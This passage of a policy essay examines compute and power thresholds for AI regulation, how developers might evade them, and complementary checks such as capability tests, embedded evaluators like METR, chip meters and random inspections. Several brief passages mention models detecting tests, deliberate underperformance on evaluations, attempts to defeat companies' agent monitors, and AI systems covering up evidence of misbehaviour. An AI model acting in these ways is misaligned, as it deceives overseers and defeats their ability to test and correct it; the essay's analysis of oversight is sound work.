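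Proposals for international agreements go further. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight and found that seven include a registry of chip locations, seven include on-site inspectors and five include monitoring of power consumption. Andrea Miotti and colleagues would require a licence above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s (about 100 H100s, or 140 kilowatts), and Anthony Aguirre above 10¹⁸ (about 1,000 H100s, or 1.4 megawatts). Both thresholds would cover sites as small as a university cluster.

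### What outsiders can see

Nearly all the electricity that enters a data centre leaves it as heat, which makes large sites hard to hide. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, according to Koopmanschap and Barten's figures. It fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs large water-cooled chillers or rows of cooling towers. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones, so the equipment looks out of place on a building this small.

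Joshua Clymer, a researcher, tested software he had built to recognise data centres in satellite images. It identified every site above 10 megawatts in the test sample but missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their detection limit rests on this one analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better. But the limit is plausible, because a 1-megawatt site can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and a 100-kilowatt site fits inside a 12-metre container.

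A 90-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP on H100s uses well above this limit, while a run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs only 4.5 megawatts, which is below it. Satellites could therefore help enforce the American threshold of 10²⁶ more easily than the European one of 10²⁵, at least until chips become another four or five times more energy-efficient.

The number of sites to check also depends heavily on the threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, few enough that an international inspectorate could realistically visit them. The same estimate gives 10,000 to 30,000 above 100 kilowatts.

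### What electricity cannot show

A power reading doesn't show whether a site is used for AI. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each. Aluminium smelters and chip factories also draw a great deal of power day and night. Ansari adds that climate simulation and financial modelling could be mistaken for AI too, and notes that no published study measures how often power monitoring would raise a false alarm.

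If the site does run AI, it may be training a model or serving customers. Its power use over a day gives a clue, because a long training run draws power steadily while a service has busy and quiet hours. This clue is becoming less reliable. *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that OpenAI will reduce its data centres' power use when demand on the grid is high, which would make even a training site's load rise and fall. Reinforcement learning also makes training harder to distinguish from serving customers, because the model spends much of its time writing answers in both cases.

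A site's electricity use also can't show how many models it is training or what they do. In 90 days, the 45-megawatt site could train one model with 10²⁶ FLOP, train ten with 10²⁵ FLOP each, or run hundreds of small experiments. A model that designs viruses can use the same power as one that translates novels.

Data from inside a site are more informative. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, using measurements such as power, network traffic and how busy the chips were. But if a cloud company runs 1,000 large jobs, 50 of which are AI training, a classifier that is wrong 5 per cent of the time on both kinds of job would correctly flag about 48 training jobs and wrongly flag about 48 others. That is accurate enough to trigger oversight but not to justify shutting anything down. Nobody has systematically tested such classifiers against customers who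 disguise their work.

### Ways round a power threshold

A company could build several small sites instead of one large one, much as Chinese conglomerates moved output to affiliates outside the energy quotas. The EU's energy rule would not detect this, because each data centre on a campus reports separately. Sanders's bill counts adjoining or "otherwise connected" sites under common control together, but a court would have to decide whether a fibre-optic cable is enough to connect sites in two different cities. Energy accounting has the same boundary problem. No case of a company splitting a data centre to stay under a power threshold appears to have become public, but this is weak evidence that companies don't do it, because most thresholds are recent or not yet law.

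Splitting a site helps only if the developer can train one model across the pieces. Suppose it divides the 45-megawatt cluster among five sites of 9 megawatts and trains a model with 400 billion parameters. One full set of updates, at 16 bits per parameter, is 800 gigabytes, which takes 64 seconds to send over a link of 100 gigabits per second. If a training step takes 3 seconds and the sites share updates after every step, the chips are idle about 95 per cent of the time. If the sites share updates only every 500 steps, the chips are idle about 4 per cent of the time, although the model may learn less from each step.

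Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* pointed to Google's research on methods of this kind as a possible way round the order's cluster trigger, which covered only machines in a single data centre. California's SB 1047 used the same speeds without that condition. Google said in 2023 that it had trained its Gemini Ultra model in several data centres, but it did so to use more chips than one site could hold, not to avoid a rule. Large companies can also afford much faster links than the one in the example. Training across sites doesn't reduce the total energy used, so a threshold on a developer's combined power would still work if officials knew about all the sites.

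Many developers train models in data centres that belong to someone else, so a power threshold applies to the owner, who may not know what the developer is doing. A customer can also divide its work among several cloud companies, none of which sees the total. Executive Order 14110 tried to address part of this problem by directing the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report large training runs by foreign customers.

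Moving a data centre abroad puts it out of reach of domestic reporting and inspection. Chinese companies have rented chips in other countries to get round export controls, but there is no clear example of a developer moving to escape a power threshold. Satellites can still find large foreign sites without the host country's permission. Electricity records are much harder to get, because a foreign utility has to cooperate. Sanders's bill would ban exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws, to discourage developers from moving.

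A site that generates its own electricity does not appear fully in a utility's records. *There's a catch with smaller AI data centers* (Lorica 2026) cites a report that Anthropic is spending $3.4 billion on gas generators at undisclosed locations. Their capacity is 1.7 gigawatts, nearly 38 times the power of the 45-megawatt site. The motive is probably to get power quickly, but stricter rules could give developers another reason to generate their own. A technology industry official told Harder that the Senate bill's charges might encourage some developers to leave the grid altogether.

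Warner's bill would require operators to report how they generate power on site. Officials could not check those figures against a utility's bills, but neighbours might alert them to a large AI site, because the generators needed to power one burn a lot of fuel and make a lot of noise, which makes the site more noticeable to people nearby. xAI, for example, faces one lawsuit over gas turbines that it allegedly ran without permits and another over noise and vibration.

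## Measures that can accompany a compute threshold

Compute totals and electricity readings help officials decide where to look, but they don't measure what a model can do or how its developer behaves. Other measures can provide some of that information, though companies can game them too.

### Testing what models can do

A capability trigger imposes extra duties when a model scores high enough on certain tests, however little compute its developer used. It deals with drift directly because it covers capable models that compute thresholds probably miss, such as OpenAI's o4-mini.

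The tests are less reliable than a count of operations. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites experiments in which trivial formatting changes to a harmful request made leading models switch between refusing and complying 5 to 20 per cent of the time. A tester who happens to use a format in which the model refuses could pass an unsafe model.

Levy and Perl would borrow a method from aviation, in which an authority sets an acceptable failure rate and testers show statistically that a system stays below it. If a model fails none of n independent tests, its true failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence. Showing a rate below one in a thousand therefore takes about 3,000 tests without a failure. The method also treats failures as accidents, whereas a criminal will keep rewording a request until the model complies.

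The calculation fails if a model detects that it is being tested, because its answers then no longer indicate how it will behave in use. Running more tests of the same kind doesn't solve this problem. Claude Fable 5.2's good behaviour score is in doubt for this reason.

Poor prompting makes a model look weaker than it is. Suppose a trigger applies to any model that solves half of a set of dangerous tasks, and a model has a 10 per cent chance of solving each task per attempt. With one attempt per task it solves about 10 per cent, but with ten attempts it solves about 65 per cent. A developer could stay under the trigger by allowing only one attempt or withholding useful tools, without falsifying anything. Outside testers should therefore set the test conditions. A regulator could also ask developers to predict their models' scores before training and look most closely at models that score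 higher than predicted, much as the Soviet bonus scheme tried to reward honest forecasts.

### Triggers based on the company

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that the law should target companies instead of models, and could select them by, for example, their yearly spending on AI research. Some of the most serious risks do not come from any one released model. A company may use an unreleased model to automate its own research, or fail to protect its training methods from theft. A spending trigger would also cover a developer that stays at the frontier through many small, efficient training runs.

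In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, the expert group that advised Governor Newsom was doubtful about general company-level thresholds (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). It worried that they could cover big traditional firms that are only trying AI out, and miss a small company with a very capable model. The worry about traditional firms is a good argument against counting employees or total revenue, but a weak one against counting AI research spending, since most of these firms spend little on it. The worry about small companies applies to every kind of company-level threshold.

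Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half. Much of the rest presumably runs ordinary services, but plenty of computing power is outside the companies that a spending trigger would cover.

A company could stay below a spending trigger by recording research as product development or moving it to an affiliate. Counting the whole group's spending would prevent the use of affiliates to avoid the trigger, as it would have for China's energy quotas. Timing is harder to fix because accounts cover the previous year, so a fast-growing start-up could release a frontier model months before its spending put it on the list.

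### Designating models and revising the threshold

If a threshold misses an efficient model, officials can designate that model individually, as the EU can, or lower the threshold for everyone. Designation is useful for models that nobody anticipated, but it usually comes late because somebody first has to notice the model. A developer can delay this by publishing few results or keeping the model for internal use. A developer whose model is designated can also complain, sometimes fairly, that officials ignored a rival's equally capable model.

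The EU's AI Act allows changes to its 10²⁵ FLOP threshold but, as Ansari points out, contains no formula for making them automatically. Ansari cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise it to 10²⁶ and review it periodically, because frontier developers keep using more compute. Raising it makes sense if the threshold is meant to cover only the frontier, but to keep covering the same dangerous capability, it should fall as efficiency rises. Bommasani and colleagues recommend stating the threshold's purpose clearly and letting officials replace the measure as well as change the number.

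Suppose a law aims at a fixed level of capability and starts with a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, which it cuts to a third of the previous value every January unless the regulator finds evidence for a different figure. If efficiency triples each year, the threshold continues to match that level of capability even when officials do nothing. If efficiency improves tenfold each year, the threshold is about 11 times too high after two years, so officials still need to check it.

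Developers might hurry to finish training runs before officials lower the threshold. Applying the threshold in force when a model is released would remove that incentive. A more serious problem is that the ratchet effect returns if officials measure efficiency from developers' own reports, because a developer that discloses a breakthrough lowers its own next threshold. Estimates based on public benchmarks are rougher, but no single company controls them.

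### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators who work inside a company can study unreleased models and compare the company's statements with its records. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, including some information about compute and training. Anthropic wants evaluators who own no shares in the company and do not depend on it.

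Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto publication. In November, OpenAI announced its own agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

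METR had already shown that it would criticise companies that gave it access. METR (2026) found that part of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a weak staff survey. METR's *Updates* describes three-week attempts to defeat the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents. Both attempts found new weaknesses.

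Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Some METR staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and METR works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR. Gyges also thinks METR has too few people for the job, and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time.

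METR has raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it depends less on money from AI companies. But it needs their permission to enter, which gives it some reason to avoid offending them. A company could also choose lenient evaluators or steer evaluators towards well-prepared staff. A law that let a regulator assign the evaluators and guaranteed them access would be a much stronger check.

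### METR's November assessment

Before the October announcement, METR had started a detailed study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR as saying that the data included training compute and benchmark scores for unreleased models.

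METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, so a regulator that looked only at compute would have missed it.

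The estimate was rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. The estimate matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a trigger at about this level. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the trigger applies when progress is twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, thinks Anthropic has already met the trigger. Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" it.

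Anthropic had been more reassuring in August, when its public risk report said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher true figure plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's public wording was defensible, but the public would not have known how close the company was to its own limit if no outsider had read the private report.

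Outsiders still cannot check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was able to publish its main conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers", which is a reasonable aim, since publishing better training methods could speed up the whole field. But METR said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion from it.

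Earlier in the year, redactions had mattered much less. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and said that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The report was about AI agents misbehaving inside companies. Redactions may be heavier when the subject is how a company makes progress, which is what a regulator needs to know to revise a compute threshold.

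A regulator or a second evaluator could read the full report under a duty of confidentiality. Mowshowitz supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, but a permanent legal right to the full report would avoid a political fight each time. Every extra reader is also a security risk. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key to public models, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

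### Checking the reported compute

According to Ansari, the most readily available check on developers' own compute figures uses records that cloud companies already keep for billing. A cloud company could add up each customer's chip-hours and send a warning at set fractions of the threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. The check misses developers that own their chips and customers that split a run among several cloud companies.

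The chips could also count their own operations. An Nvidia H100 already has counters for this, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and someone with access to the chip's control software might alter them. One proposed meter would add 10,000 small security blocks to each chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. The blocks would need little space, since together they would equal at most 0.5 per cent of an H100's 80 billion transistors, but the meters would take years to introduce. No working prototype existed in early 2026, and Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then four more years before enough chips had the meters.

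If efficiency tripled each year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of about 400 to 6,600 over those five and a half to eight years. Unless the threshold were revised regularly, the meters would be measuring compliance with an obsolete number. Like billing records, they also couldn't distinguish compute used for finished models from compute used for failed experiments.

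### Incident reports and duties after release

Incident reports help with dangers that earlier checks missed. Bommasani and colleagues recommend them because even a perfectly designed safety policy cannot prevent every harm, and existing regulators may be able to act on the reports. A company can keep its number of reports low by not looking for incidents or by calling them minor, just as some police departments left crimes unrecorded. Protecting whistleblowers and not punishing companies for reporting promptly can help counter this. METR has warned that AI systems may cover up evidence of their misbehaviour, so companies need to protect their logs from the models they are monitoring.

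Duties can also cover how people use a model, which matters when extra computation during use makes it more capable. Ansari examined twenty mechanisms for monitoring and controlling models in use, and found that fifteen rely on technology that major providers already run commercially. But the mechanisms work mainly when the provider cooperates and the user is not very skilled, and none was adequate against a government running the model itself. If anyone can download a model's parameters, users can also remove some of its safeguards through further training. Monitoring every request would invade users' privacy far more than counting the compute in a training run, so it makes sense to concentrate identity checks on the heaviest users.

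### Using several checks, some without warning

Suppose a developer can save $4 million by hiding a training run, and the fine for doing so is $20 million. If a single check has a 10 per cent chance of finding the run, the expected fine is $2 million and cheating pays. With three independent checks of the same quality, the chance that at least one finds it is:

1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27 per cent

The expected fine is now $5.4 million, which is more than the company would gain by cheating. This holds only if the checks use different evidence. If a compute audit, an evaluator and an incident report all depend on the same company log, one false entry can cause all three to miss the violation.

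Using several measures can also expose attempts to game one of them. If a developer uses distillation to lower its compute, the model still scores high on tests. If the developer makes the model do badly on the tests, customers may get suspiciously better results than the testers did.

Inspections and tests are harder to prepare for when they come as a surprise. A company that knows the date of an inspection can tidy its records beforehand, and one that knows the test questions can train a model on them. If an inspection could come on any day of the year, the easiest way to prepare may be to keep honest records all year.

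Surprise inspections leave companies with less certainty. Two developers with nearly identical models could face different amounts of scrutiny, and an inspection disrupts a firm of 30 people more than one of 3,000. Officials could also use their discretion to punish a company they dislike. A fair compromise would be to publish the duties, the penalties and the odds of inspection, choose companies at random, and keep only the dates and test questions secret.

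### A distilled model below the threshold

Suppose a start-up with a research budget of $50 million distils a rival's frontier model into its own. Training uses 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which takes 90 days on about 1,600 rented H100s and costs about $7 million. The new model scores near the frontier, and the start-up plans to make it available for anyone to download from day 120.

The costs below are based on an assumed $300,000 a year per evaluator, not counting computing. At that rate, two people working for two weeks cost about $23,000, and a study as large as METR's costs about $160,000.

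| Measure | Would it catch the model? | When | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP | no | never | none |
| A 10²⁵ threshold after one threefold cut | yes | before training | duties for every run above about $5 million |
| Research spending above $1 billion | no | never | none |
| Cloud warnings at 25 and 50 per cent of 10²⁵ FLOP | yes, but only as a large run | days 45 and 90 | many harmless alerts |
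| Short test by outsiders before release | probably | about day 105 | $23,000 |
| Designation by officials | probably | weeks or months after release | about $160,000 for a full study |
| Incident report | only if something goes wrong | after the harm | the harm itself |

The short outside test looks like the best value, at about 0.3 per cent of the cost of training, but it would have to be mandatory. The EU could require it for every model above 10²³ FLOP, its guideline for general-purpose models. If 200 models a year exceeded that figure, testing them all would cost about $4.6 million. The start-up could still try to train its model to do badly on the test, so officials would need to compare the result with how the model performed for early users.

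If a large company had built the same model, the spending trigger would have applied before training, and any embedded evaluators could have watched the distillation. The start-up has none. The rival might notice a customer collecting an unusual number of answers from its model, unless the start-up spread its requests over many accounts.

Officials could get a much earlier warning by studying the rival's model when it first appeared. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the best freely downloadable models trail the best closed ones in cyber capability by six to seven months. That is enough time to repair some but not all vulnerable software. Officials could use designation after day 120 to impose duties on the start-up, but they would have no way to recall the copies. If the start-up owned its chips and kept the model to itself, officials might not learn of it until an employee came forward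 or something went wrong.
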